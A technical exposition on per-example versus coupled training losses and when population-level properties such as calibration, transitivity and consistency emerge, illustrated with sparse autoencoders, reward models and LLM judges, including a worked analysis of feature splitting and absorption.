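# Per-example losses and population-level consistency in learned representations and evaluators

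## Losses computed one example at a time

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make another number, the loss, as small as possible. In most training today, the model processes each example, a formula turns the result into a penalty, and the loss is the average of these penalties over the training data.

Some of the properties people want from a trained model are population-level, meaning they can be seen only in its outputs over many inputs. Whether a grader's preferences form a ranking is one such property, since testing it takes at least three essays. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, is another. An average of single-example penalties has no term for these properties, but minimising it sometimes produces them anyway. Why this works in some cases and fails in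 others matters to anyone who builds interpretability tools or automated graders, since both usually rely on losses of this kind.

### Per-example and coupled losses

Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an example $x$, where $x$ includes the label if there is one. A per-example loss has the form

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,x_i\big).$$

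Each term needs one example and the model's output on it. Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, call such a loss decomposable, and their criterion is that one can calculate each term independently of the others. A coupled, or non-decomposable, loss contains a term that depends on several outputs jointly and that no average of this form reproduces. Li and Wu (2026), in *A stochastic gradient algorithm for non-separable optimization with convergence guarantee*, write the general case as

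$$L(\theta)=F\big(f_\theta(x_1),\dots,f_\theta(x_N)\big),$$

where $F$ acts on all the outputs at once.

The derivative of a smooth loss with respect to one output shows whether the loss is per-example or coupled. This derivative measures how hard training pushes on that output and in which direction. It depends only on that output and its own example if the loss is per-example, but changes with some other output if the loss is coupled.

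Squared error passes the test for a per-example loss: the push on a prediction $f$ with target $y$ is proportional to $f-y$. Correlation does not. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *B2P-Corr*, work out the corresponding weight when the goal is a high Pearson correlation $\rho$ between predictions and targets:

$$\frac{t-\rho\,p}{s}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the target exceeds the average target, $p$ is the same quantity for the prediction, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the predictions. All averages and standard deviations are computed over the whole population, so the same prediction for the same target can be pushed up in one population and down in another.

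Losses built on pairs are harder to classify. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how often a classifier scores a positive example above a negative one. Hu and colleagues use it as their main example of a non-decomposable loss, while Kar, Narasimhan and Jain (2018), in *Online and Stochastic Gradient Methods for Non-decomposable Loss Functions*, point out that it still decomposes over pairs of points. Both are right, because they count different things as one example. From here on, an example is whatever arrives with its own label, either a single item or a single labelled comparison. AUC is then coupled, because the labels belong to single items and the loss forms the pairs. A loss on pairs that a human has already compared is a per-example loss.

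### What a batch does, and what shared parameters do

Training rarely computes the full average at every step. It draws a batch of examples, averages their penalties, and moves the parameters slightly against the gradient of that average. The batch average is still a sum of separate terms, and no term depends on the other examples in the batch, so this is not joint training. *Mutual Information Maximization for Simple and Accurate Part-Of-Speech Induction* (2018) gives the formal condition that, when the data is split into batches, the mean of the batch gradients should equal the full gradient plus a bias $\epsilon$. Any loss that decomposes over batches meets this condition with $\epsilon=0$.

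The average of a coupled loss over random batches generally does not equal its value on the whole population because, as Li and Wu stress, restricting the loss to a batch changes the function $F$ itself. Correlation at a batch size of two is the extreme case. Two distinct points always lie on a line, so their correlation is $+1$ or $-1$ whatever the population correlation. For normally distributed data with a true correlation of 0.5, the average over random pairs is one third. A small change in a prediction also leaves the value at $+1$ or $-1$, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing.

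If a per-example loss never couples examples, something else must explain why training on one sentence affects a model's behaviour on another. The explanation is that both pass through the same parameters. Suppose training takes one small step of size $\eta$ on example $x$. To a first approximation, the output on a different input $x'$ moves by

$$-\eta\,\ell'\big(f_\theta(x)\big)\;\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x),$$

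where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the penalty with respect to the output. The dot product at the end measures how far the two inputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. Theorists know it as the neural tangent kernel, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the channel through which loss information travels from training points to test points. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same decomposition to language models, to quantify how fine-tuning on one prompt shifts the answer to another.

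The dot product of two examples' gradients can be positive, negative or close to zero. In a lookup table with a separate entry for each input, it is exactly zero for different inputs, so training on one example doesn't change the others. In a neural network, it depends on the architecture and on what the network has learned so far. A per-example loss has no term that pushes the gradients to agree. So when training on such a loss produces a population-level property, either the property follows from the individual terms taken together, or it is a by-product of how the model is built and trained.

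### Dictionaries, reward models and judges

The first of three cases comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. While a language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), each of its layers produces a long vector of numbers, an activation. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites that vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic design. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list $z$ of non-negative numbers, one for each unit, or latent, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

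$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the dictionary direction of one latent. The loss for one activation is

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values times a constant $\lambda$, which penalises active latents so that most stay at zero. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each activation, so it minimises only the reconstruction error.

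Users of an SAE also want one concept to stay on one latent across all text, and a second training run to find the same dictionary. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, therefore treat recovery of the intended structure as a separate endpoint from reconstruction and sparsity. Gao and colleagues mention a limiting case in which an autoencoder with unlimited latents and $k=1$ could spread its directions densely through the space and reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single latent. Each term of the loss would be as low as possible, but the dictionary would have no structure. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, attribute two familiar defects of real dictionaries to the lack of any constraint across samples. These are feature splitting, where several latents divide up one concept, and feature absorption, where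 a general latent fails to activate on cases where a more specific one activates instead.

BatchTopK SAEs are not purely per-example, because a whole batch shares a budget of active latents. A complicated activation can use more of them and a simple one fewer. This couples the examples only in how many latents fire, and Jin and colleagues note that BatchTopK still has no mechanism for organising the latents among themselves.

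Reward models are the second case. A reward model scores answers, and developers then train another model to produce answers that score well. Its input is a prompt $x$ with one answer $y$, and its output is a single number $r(x,y)$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes the usual construction: a language model with one extra linear layer that reads the score off the final token. The training data are comparisons, each made of a prompt, a preferred answer $y^w$ and a rejected answer $y^l$. The Bradley-Terry model links scores to comparisons by making the chance that one answer beats another a logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores. The loss for one pair, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives it, is

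$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big).$$

The penalty is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the loss depends only on these differences, adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. The loss therefore gives no direct information about whether an answer is good in absolute terms.

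In reward-model training, too, examples can share a batch even though the loss treats each one separately. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, the developers collected between four and nine answers per prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports batches of 64 prompts, each batch holding up to 2,304 comparisons. The textbook explains that keeping a prompt's comparisons together reduces overfitting. The loss is still a weighted average of terms for single comparisons, with no term that checks three comparisons against each other.

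Developers want a reward model to place all the answers to a prompt on a single scale, in the order people would choose, including pairs that nobody compared. The model's form partly achieves this, because the network scores each answer without regard to its opponent, so an answer gets the same score in every comparison. But the labels may not fit on one scale. For example, no set of scores can match a preference cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

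The third case is the judge model, a language model that grades or compares answers in words. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines one trial as a random mapping from a set of inputs to a verdict of A, B or a tie. The inputs are a question, two candidate answers, a prompt template, and settings such as the order of the answers and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. In a second mode, the judge sees one answer at a time and returns a score from 1 to 10.

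A prompted judge gets its parameters from earlier training and minimises no loss while judging. Much of that training is next-token prediction, with a loss for each token. Fine-tuning the judge on labelled verdicts typically adds a loss for each labelled prompt. The judge also handles examples separately in use, since an ordinary call carries no record of earlier verdicts. Yet people combine thousands of verdicts into leaderboards, which makes sense only if the verdicts are consistent, meaning that the same answer wins when two answers swap places and no three answers form a cycle. A widely used judge prompt, which the textbook reproduces, tells the model not to let the order of the answers influence its decision. A single call cannot show whether the model has complied, because the effect of order is a difference between two calls.

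### Three meanings of "consistent"

People call all of these models consistent or inconsistent, and they mean different things by it.

Consistency can mean that a single trained model's outputs agree with one another when the input varies and the parameters stay fixed. A latent that fires for the same concept in different contexts is consistent in this sense, and so is a judge whose preferences contain no cycles. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) applies two long-standing terms from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to language models. Internal consistency is the degree to which several indicators of one trait yield coherent responses, and parallel-forms reliability is stability across differently worded versions of the same prompt.

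Another kind of consistency is agreement between training runs or repeated queries, where the input stays fixed and chance varies. For a dictionary, the randomness includes the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, worry that dictionaries which vary from run to run make the analyses built on them hard to reproduce. For a judge, the randomness comes from sampling. Yagubyan measures it with a flip rate, the share of repeated trials that depart from the most common verdict, so a judge that picks A in 40 trials out of 50 has a flip rate of 20%. The two cases need different fixes because repeated queries go to one set of parameters, while two seeds produce two models, and a loss for one run cannot constrain the other unless the two are trained together.

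The last is agreement with the truth, which measurement theorists discuss as validity. For a reward model, the truth is usually what people prefer, and for a judge it may be human verdicts or objectively correct answers. For a dictionary, it is the set of features that the language model really uses, which researchers cannot observe directly. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a direct comparison is possible only in synthetic studies, where the researcher built the data from a known dictionary.

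A judge can be consistent in one of these senses but not another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first. It gives the same verdict each time a question is repeated, but prefers the other answer when the two are swapped. A judge that always picks the longer answer passes both tests, and its preferences never form a cycle because lengths form a ranking. It may still be wrong about quality every time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore score separately whether a verdict stays the same when only the surface of an answer changes and whether it changes when the quality does. A judge that declares every comparison a tie gets full marks on the first measure and none on the second.

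Consistency checks can therefore reveal errors without an answer key, but they can't establish that a judge is correct. If a judge prefers A to B in one order and B to A in the other, at least one verdict is wrong. If the two verdicts agree, both may still be wrong. Inferring an error from inconsistency also assumes that the truth is consistent, which may not hold for human preferences. A group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and an evaluator that reproduced the group's preferences faithfully would reproduce that cycle.

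## Which global properties per-example losses secure

Many models trained on ordinary per-example losses are well calibrated, even though calibration is a property of outputs across a population and no term of such a loss compares two outputs. Theorists have worked out conditions under which to expect this.

### Calibration

Take a group of cases in which an event happens 80% of the time, and a model that gives every case a probability of 0.6. Log loss, the usual penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Here it is 0.511 when the event happens and 0.916 when it doesn't. No single case reveals the mistake, since either outcome can follow a forecast of 0.6. But the average over the group is higher at 0.6 than at 0.8:

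$$-0.8\ln 0.6-0.2\ln 0.4=0.592,\qquad -0.8\ln 0.8-0.2\ln 0.2=0.500.$$

The gradient also reflects the error. In log-odds, the push on a prediction equals the outcome (1 or 0) minus the prediction. At a prediction of 0.6, ten typical cases give eight upward pushes of 0.4 and two downward pushes of 0.6, for a net upward push of 2.0. At 0.8, eight upward pushes of 0.2 cancel two downward pushes of 0.8. Although each case has its own separate term in the loss, the pushes add up in the parameters that the predictions share.

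Log loss and squared error are both proper, meaning that the average penalty for an event is lowest when the forecast equals the event's true probability. Absolute error is not proper, because for an event with a 60% chance, a forecast of 100% gives the lowest average absolute error.

If a model could output any probability for any input, minimising a proper loss would yield the true probabilities, which are calibrated. Real models are more limited and rarely reach the minimum, but *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a weaker condition is enough. A post-processing rule changes a model's output without looking at the input, for example by replacing 0.6 with 0.8. If no simple post-processing rule lowers the loss much, the model is close to calibrated, even if its loss is far above the minimum.

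For squared error, they measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)=\max_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\big],$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $\eta$ ranges over functions with values between $-1$ and $1$ that change no faster than their argument. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in loss from adding to each prediction a shift that changes no faster than the prediction does. The theorem is

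$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2\;\le\;\text{gap}\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

In the example, every prediction is 0.2 too low, so the smooth calibration error is 0.2. Moving the predictions to 0.8 cuts the squared error from 0.20 to 0.16, a gap of 0.04, or exactly $0.2^2$. A similar inequality holds for log loss if the shifts apply to log-odds.

Logistic regression can fail the condition. In an example from the same paper, half the cases are negative, with inputs spread evenly from $-3$ to 1, and half are positive, with inputs spread evenly from $-1$ to 3. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0 below $-1$, one half between $-1$ and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its predictions rise across the middle range, where the true probability is constant. It can also represent a constant forecast of 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated, but that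 forecast has a higher log loss than the fitted curve.

Deep networks have an advantage because a few extra layers can compute a smooth adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that a well-trained network will already have made any adjustment this easy. They also explain why older image classifiers were often badly calibrated. Calibration depends on the loss on new cases, but those classifiers fitted small training sets perfectly, so a low training loss no longer meant a low loss on new cases.

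A small calibration error guarantees less than perfect calibration does. In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) recall a classic result that no post-processing of a perfectly calibrated predictor can lower any proper loss. But suppose a model outputs 0.49 whenever an event is certain and 0.51 whenever it is impossible, and each case is equally common. Its smooth calibration error is only about 0.005, yet anyone who bets on the event when the forecast is above 0.5 and against it when the forecast is below 0.5 loses every time. Gopalan and colleagues show that adding random noise to the forecasts restores a guarantee.

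### Subgroups, variances and related events

Forecasts can be calibrated overall yet too low for one group and too high for another. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group of a large collection. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) considers all the groups that a network of $k$ nodes can pick out. Suppose a network of $n$ nodes comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest squared error possible at its size. Then, for any $\alpha>0$, it is multicalibrated for these groups with an error of at most $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$, except at no more than $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$.

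The proof shows that if the forecasts are off for some group, adding a correction built from the small network that identifies the group lowers the loss by more than $\alpha+\varepsilon$. The corrected network is only slightly larger than the original. So either the original's loss was not within $\varepsilon$ of the best at its size, or the best possible loss drops by more than $\alpha$ between the two sizes. Only a limited number of such drops are possible, because the best loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size.

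With $k=100$ and $\alpha=0.01$, there are at most 10,200 exceptional sizes, and the error is about 0.1 when $\varepsilon$ is negligible. Because the error is weighted by group size, this bound is loose for small groups, and it rules out nothing for a group that makes up a tenth of the population or less. The theorem concerns networks that nearly minimise the loss, and Błasiok and colleagues caution that it does not cover any particular training algorithm or imply that training produces fairness automatically.

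No per-example loss can secure certain statistics, and variance is the standard example. Suppose a loss $\ell(r,y)$, for a report $r$ and an observation $y$, were always lowest on average at the variance. A quantity that is always 0 has zero variance, and so does one that is always 1, so $r=0$ would minimise both $\ell(r,0)$ and $\ell(r,1)$. It would then also minimise their average, which is the expected loss for a fair coin, even though a fair coin has a variance of 0.25.

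Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, show that a loss on two observations succeeds:

$$\big(r-\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2\big)^2.$$

Half the squared difference between two independent draws equals the variance on average, so predicting the variance minimises the expected squared error against this quantity. This loss needs pairs of examples drawn from the same distribution. The usual alternative is to predict the mean and the mean square, each with its own per-example loss, and compute the variance from them. Noarov and Roth (2023) prove in *The Scope of Multicalibration* that, under mild conditions, multicalibration is possible for a continuous statistic if and only if some per-example loss is minimised at that statistic. Means and quantiles meet this condition, but variance meets it only together with the mean.

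Proper losses also penalise forecasts that contradict each other. Let E be heavy rain tomorrow and F any rain tomorrow, so that E cannot happen without F. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, compare two forecasts for such a pair of events, adding up the squared errors:

| What happens | 0.6 for E, 0.9 for F | 0.95 for E, 0.55 for F |
|---|---|---|
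| Both E and F | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| F only | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| Neither | 1.17 | 1.205 |

The forecast in the last column is incoherent because it gives E a higher probability than F, and it does worse in every case. Predd and colleagues prove more generally that, for continuous losses that are lowest only at the true probability, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty whatever happens. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaces continuity with the weakest condition that still gives the result.

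### From single tokens to whole answers

Language models learn from a log loss on each token, but people care about sentences and answers. Training on tokens is, in principle, also training on documents, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the token losses add up to the log loss of the whole text.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) shows how minimizing next-token loss can make the output of recurrent networks, an older type of language model, hard to distinguish from real text. The result covers tests of limited size that examine $k$ consecutive tokens. If such a test can distinguish the model's text from real text, reweighting the model's output against whatever the test detects lowers the token loss. So once a slightly larger network no longer achieves a noticeably lower minimum loss,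 no such test can succeed by more than a small margin, even if nobody knew the test in advance.

Computation limits what a model can write from left to right. To continue "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", the model has to factor the number, whereas a program that chose the primes first and multiplied them could easily produce the same sentence.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) examined whether calibration extends to the meanings of answers. For each question, they sampled 50 answers from a model, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In a semantically calibrated model, for example, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

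Their explanation extends the post-processing argument. Suppose the largest group is right only 60% of the time when its share is 70%. Making every answer in that group somewhat less probable would then lower the log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no such improvement is possible. The rest of their argument is partly conjecture, backed by proofs of weaker statements. They assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn. They also assume that this improvement is easy to learn if the model can predict, before writing the first token, how its answers will be distributed over meanings. That prediction does not require identifying the correct answer.

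The theory therefore predicts that base models, which have only learned to predict text, will be calibrated on questions similar to their training data when they answer without step-by-step reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on two mathematics and two factual datasets, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones. Reasoning made them poorly calibrated on mathematics, where a model usually cannot predict its final answer before working it out. For the base version of Qwen3-8B on mostly competition-level problems, the calibration error was 0.017 for short answers, 0.031 for full sentences and 0.203 with reasoning.

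They also trained a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers directly from the question, for 15 combinations of model size and answer style. Calibration was better where the add-on predicted well, which supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the overall pattern does.

Further training can reduce this calibration. A version of Mistral 7B that was fine-tuned on example answers and also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) was less well calibrated than either the base model or a version fine-tuned only on example answers. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its loss is also per-example, with one term for each labelled comparison, but it is not a proper loss for the probabilities of answers, so a per-example loss does not always yield calibration.

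### Order built into the model

A model's architecture can guarantee a property regardless of the loss. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so its preferences are transitive even before training, when its parameters are random and its ranking is meaningless. The architecture of a judge model that reads two answers and outputs a verdict doesn't impose this constraint, so the judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

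### Three ways to lose a global property

When the architecture does not guarantee a property, the loss can still secure it if any model that violates the property could achieve a lower loss. This condition can fail in three ways.

**The loss is the same with and without the property.** Consider an autoencoder with dictionary $D$ and code $z$, trained only on reconstruction error. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

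$$Dz=(DQ)(Q^{-1}z),$$

so the dictionary $DQ$ with the code $Q^{-1}z$ gives the same reconstruction. If $Q$ is a rotation by 45 degrees, a concept that put a value of 1 on one latent now puts 0.71 on that latent and $-0.71$ on another. A linear encoder can produce the new code as easily as the old one, and since the tie holds for every activation, more data cannot break it. An extra term can break it without any cost in reconstruction. A sparsity penalty does part of this work, but dictionaries still differ between training runs.

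**The loss is lower without the property.** In the logistic regression example, the calibrated constant forecast had the higher loss. Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders is another example, since turning off a general latent can reduce the sparsity penalty. Collapse is an extreme case, because a loss that only pulls related examples together is lowest when the model gives every input the same output.

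A useful structure sometimes appears early in training and then disappears. In *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), models trained on three synthetic languages, where each context had only one next token, first arranged contexts by the hidden factors they shared. With enough capacity and training time, they came to arrange contexts only by next token. When a loss is lower without the desired property, keeping that property requires either accepting a higher value of the original loss or stopping training early.

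**Consistency across token orders holds only at an optimum that training does not reach.** By the chain rule of probability, a text has the same probability whether its tokens are predicted forward, backward or in a fixed shuffled order, so models trained on different orders should agree once they have learned the true distribution. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 27 GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience papers. The forward and backward models nearly agreed, with correlations above 0.99 across texts, but the forward models predicted slightly better, and their advantage grew with model size. The models trained on shuffled text did much worse than either.

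Long generated texts show a similar failure. A model's entropy is its average log loss on text it has written itself. If the model matched human text exactly, this would equal its log loss on human text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that the entropy of base models rises as the text gets longer. In training, the model continues human text, but in use it continues its own, so small errors accumulate. By their fitted exponents, a model ten times larger has an error only about 11% smaller on prose, but about half as large on code. They prove that the error can be corrected without raising the log loss, but the correction requires predicting the entropy of everything that might follow each candidate token. Reasoning creates a similar obstacle for semantic calibration, because there too the model would have to predict what it will go on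 to write.

Consistency between a model's separate answers is another such property. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures contradictions by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's probabilities. True probabilities would allow no such profit. Likewise, a judge model that always picked the better of two answers would pick the same one whichever order they were shown in. Accurate labels therefore do not train a judge to contradict itself, but a judge trained on a finite set of them can still do so on pairs it has not seen.

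## Feature splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

Feature splitting often appears when a sparse autoencoder's dictionary grows. A small autoencoder has a single latent for a broad concept such as mathematics, while a larger one trained on the same activations has several narrower latents for algebra, geometry and so on. Each narrow latent may be easy to understand, but none of them fires on all mathematical text.

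In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs that have its feature. For example, a latent that seems to mean "starts with S", because it fires on most words that begin with S, may not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction, so the reconstruction still contains the first-letter information. Someone who looked only at the general latent's strongest activations would see words beginning with S and have no reason to suspect an exception.

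### What the sparsity penalty rewards

Suppose that 80 activations in a training set contain a parent feature ("starts with S") at size 1. Another 20 contain the parent at size 1 and a child feature ("short") at size 0.5. The two features are perpendicular, every dictionary direction has length 1, and the rest of the training set contains neither feature.

One possible dictionary has a latent for the parent and another for the child. In a second dictionary, the child's latent absorbs the parent on the 20 joint samples. That latent points along the parent plus half of the child, so by Pythagoras its activation must be $\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}=1.118$.

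| | Separate latents | Child latent absorbs parent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent, 80 parent-only samples | 80 | 80 |
| Parent latent, 20 joint samples | 20 | 0 |
| Child latent, 20 joint samples | 10 | 22.4 |
| Summed activations | 110 | 102.4 |
| Active latents per joint sample | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct everything exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower with absorption. The whole reduction comes from 20 separate terms of the loss, each of which falls from 1.5 to 1.118. The parent latent now fires on only 80 of the 100 samples that contain the parent, but no term of the loss penalises this.

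Splitting can lower the loss in the same way. Suppose 50 activations about algebra and 50 about geometry share a mathematics component of size 1, and each has a component of size 0.5 for its own topic. A single mathematics latent leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every sample. Two latents, each combining mathematics with one topic, remove the error with a summed activation of 111.8. Three latents, one for mathematics and one for each topic, also remove it, but their activations sum to 150. If the penalty is small, growing the dictionary from one latent to two therefore splits the concept, and reuniting it when a third latent is added would not lower the loss.

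Splitting sometimes leaves the loss unchanged. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) model a pure split, in which several latents share one direction and divide the inputs among themselves. The reconstruction, the summed activations and the number of active latents are the same as for a single latent. The loss therefore does not determine whether or how the concept splits, so dictionaries can differ between seeds.

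### The general result for L1 and TopK

Jin and colleagues prove a lemma that covers the toy example. Let a joint sample contain the parent at size $z_1$ and the child at size $z_2$, and let the child's latent take over a fraction $\alpha$ of the parent. The two activations become

$$\underbrace{(1-\alpha)z_1}_{\text{parent latent}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2+z_2^2}}_{\text{absorbing latent}}.$$

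Compared with separate latents, the L1 penalty, which adds up the activations, falls in proportion to

$$\alpha z_1+z_2-\sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2+z_2^2}.$$

This reduction in the penalty is positive whenever $\alpha z_1$ and $z_2$ are both positive, because the two short sides of a right-angled triangle are together longer than the hypotenuse. The reduction also increases with $\alpha$. In the toy data, the penalty on a joint sample is 1.5 with no absorption, 1.207 with half absorption and 1.118 with full absorption, so training can move towards full absorption in small steps that each lower the penalty.

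With TopK, full absorption represents a joint sample with one latent instead of two. This frees one of the $k$ slots for another feature, which lowers the reconstruction error. This part of the lemma compares only the end points, $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. At any $\alpha$ in between, both latents are still active, so absorption frees no slot.

The formula that Jin and colleagues print for the absorbing latent's direction has its weights reversed. With $L_1$ for the parent's direction and $L_2$ for the child's, the formula is $(1-\alpha)L_1+\alpha L_2$, rescaled to length 1. At $\alpha=0$ this is the parent's own direction, whereas their text describes a latent perpendicular to the parent. Swapping the weights makes the formula agree with the text, but the activations in the lemma need a different direction:

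$$\alpha z_1L_1+z_2L_2,$$

again rescaled. A latent has only one direction, so a single direction can fit every joint sample only if the ratio of child to parent is the same in all of them. The lemma assumes equally good reconstruction, and with partly or fully absorbed parents this fixed ratio is what makes the reconstruction exact. Suvorikova and colleagues state the assumption openly in their own model of absorption, where the two features have proportional activations wherever they overlap.

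Features in a language model probably vary in size, which weakens the result without overturning it. Suppose the parent in one joint sample of the toy data has size 1.2 instead of 1. The absorbing latent supplies 1 and the parent latent adds the missing 0.2. The reconstruction is exact, and the summed activation is 1.32, against 1.7 for separate latents. If the parent has size 0.8, the absorbing latent supplies too much of it, and the parent latent cannot subtract the excess because activations are never negative. The smallest achievable squared error is then 0.008. Absorption still gives a lower total loss than separate latents if $\lambda$, the weight on the sparsity penalty, is above about 0.02.

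### How researchers found and measured absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered the effect while testing whether latents work as classifiers. They tested the first letter of a word because its labels are known. Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, can complete prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" after a few examples. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a direction for each letter, on the model's activations. They compared the probe with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the same model, and no SAE matched the probe's performance.

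In one dictionary for the model's layer 3, latent 6510 seems to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is at most 1, is 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

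To see which latent the model relied on, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on "short". When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the overlap in direction alone, because it links the absorbed part of the latent to the model's behaviour.

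To count such cases, they first identify all the latents that track a letter. They train classifiers on one latent, then two, and so on, and treat a jump in F1 of more than 0.03 as a sign of splitting. One dictionary, for example, has separate latents for capital and lowercase L. Next they collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of the letter's latents are silent. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the model's spelling meets two conditions: its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent. The absorption rate for a letter is

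$$\frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. These included hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets, some of them TopK, that they trained on Llama and Qwen models. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), mean absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary width and sparsity. First-letter latents in sparser dictionaries tended to miss many words starting with their letter but rarely fire on other words, while those in less sparse dictionaries tended to catch more of the right words but fire on more wrong ones.

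The measure misses absorption when the main latent still fires weakly or when several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the text. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, revises the measure to detect partial absorption and several absorbing latents at once. Both versions depend on the probe, and the survey cautions that a direction learned from human labels may not be a unit the model uses.

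Jin and colleagues used SAEBench to test five BatchTopK dictionaries of 65,536 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with different seeds. The absorption rate averaged 0.19, while the number of latents per letter averaged only 1.10. A dictionary can therefore show almost no splitting on this task even though its general latents fail to fire on many tokens they should cover.

The results of Jin and colleagues also suggest a narrower cause than the one they propose, the lack of a constraint across samples. Matryoshka SAEs require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct each activation by itself, so the loss rises when a general latent fails to fire where it should. This requirement compares no examples with each other, yet it cut the absorption rate to 0.04 in the same test, with slightly worse reconstruction. In the toy data, a penalty on squared activations would also be per-example,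 but it would equal 1.25 for a joint sample with or without absorption. SAEs don't use this penalty because it wouldn't produce sparse codes. The incentive for absorption therefore comes from the way the usual objectives reward sparsity within each sample. The remedy Jin and colleagues propose, a penalty computed across a batch, reverses the preference for absorption by a different mechanism.

### Co-occurrence as the cause

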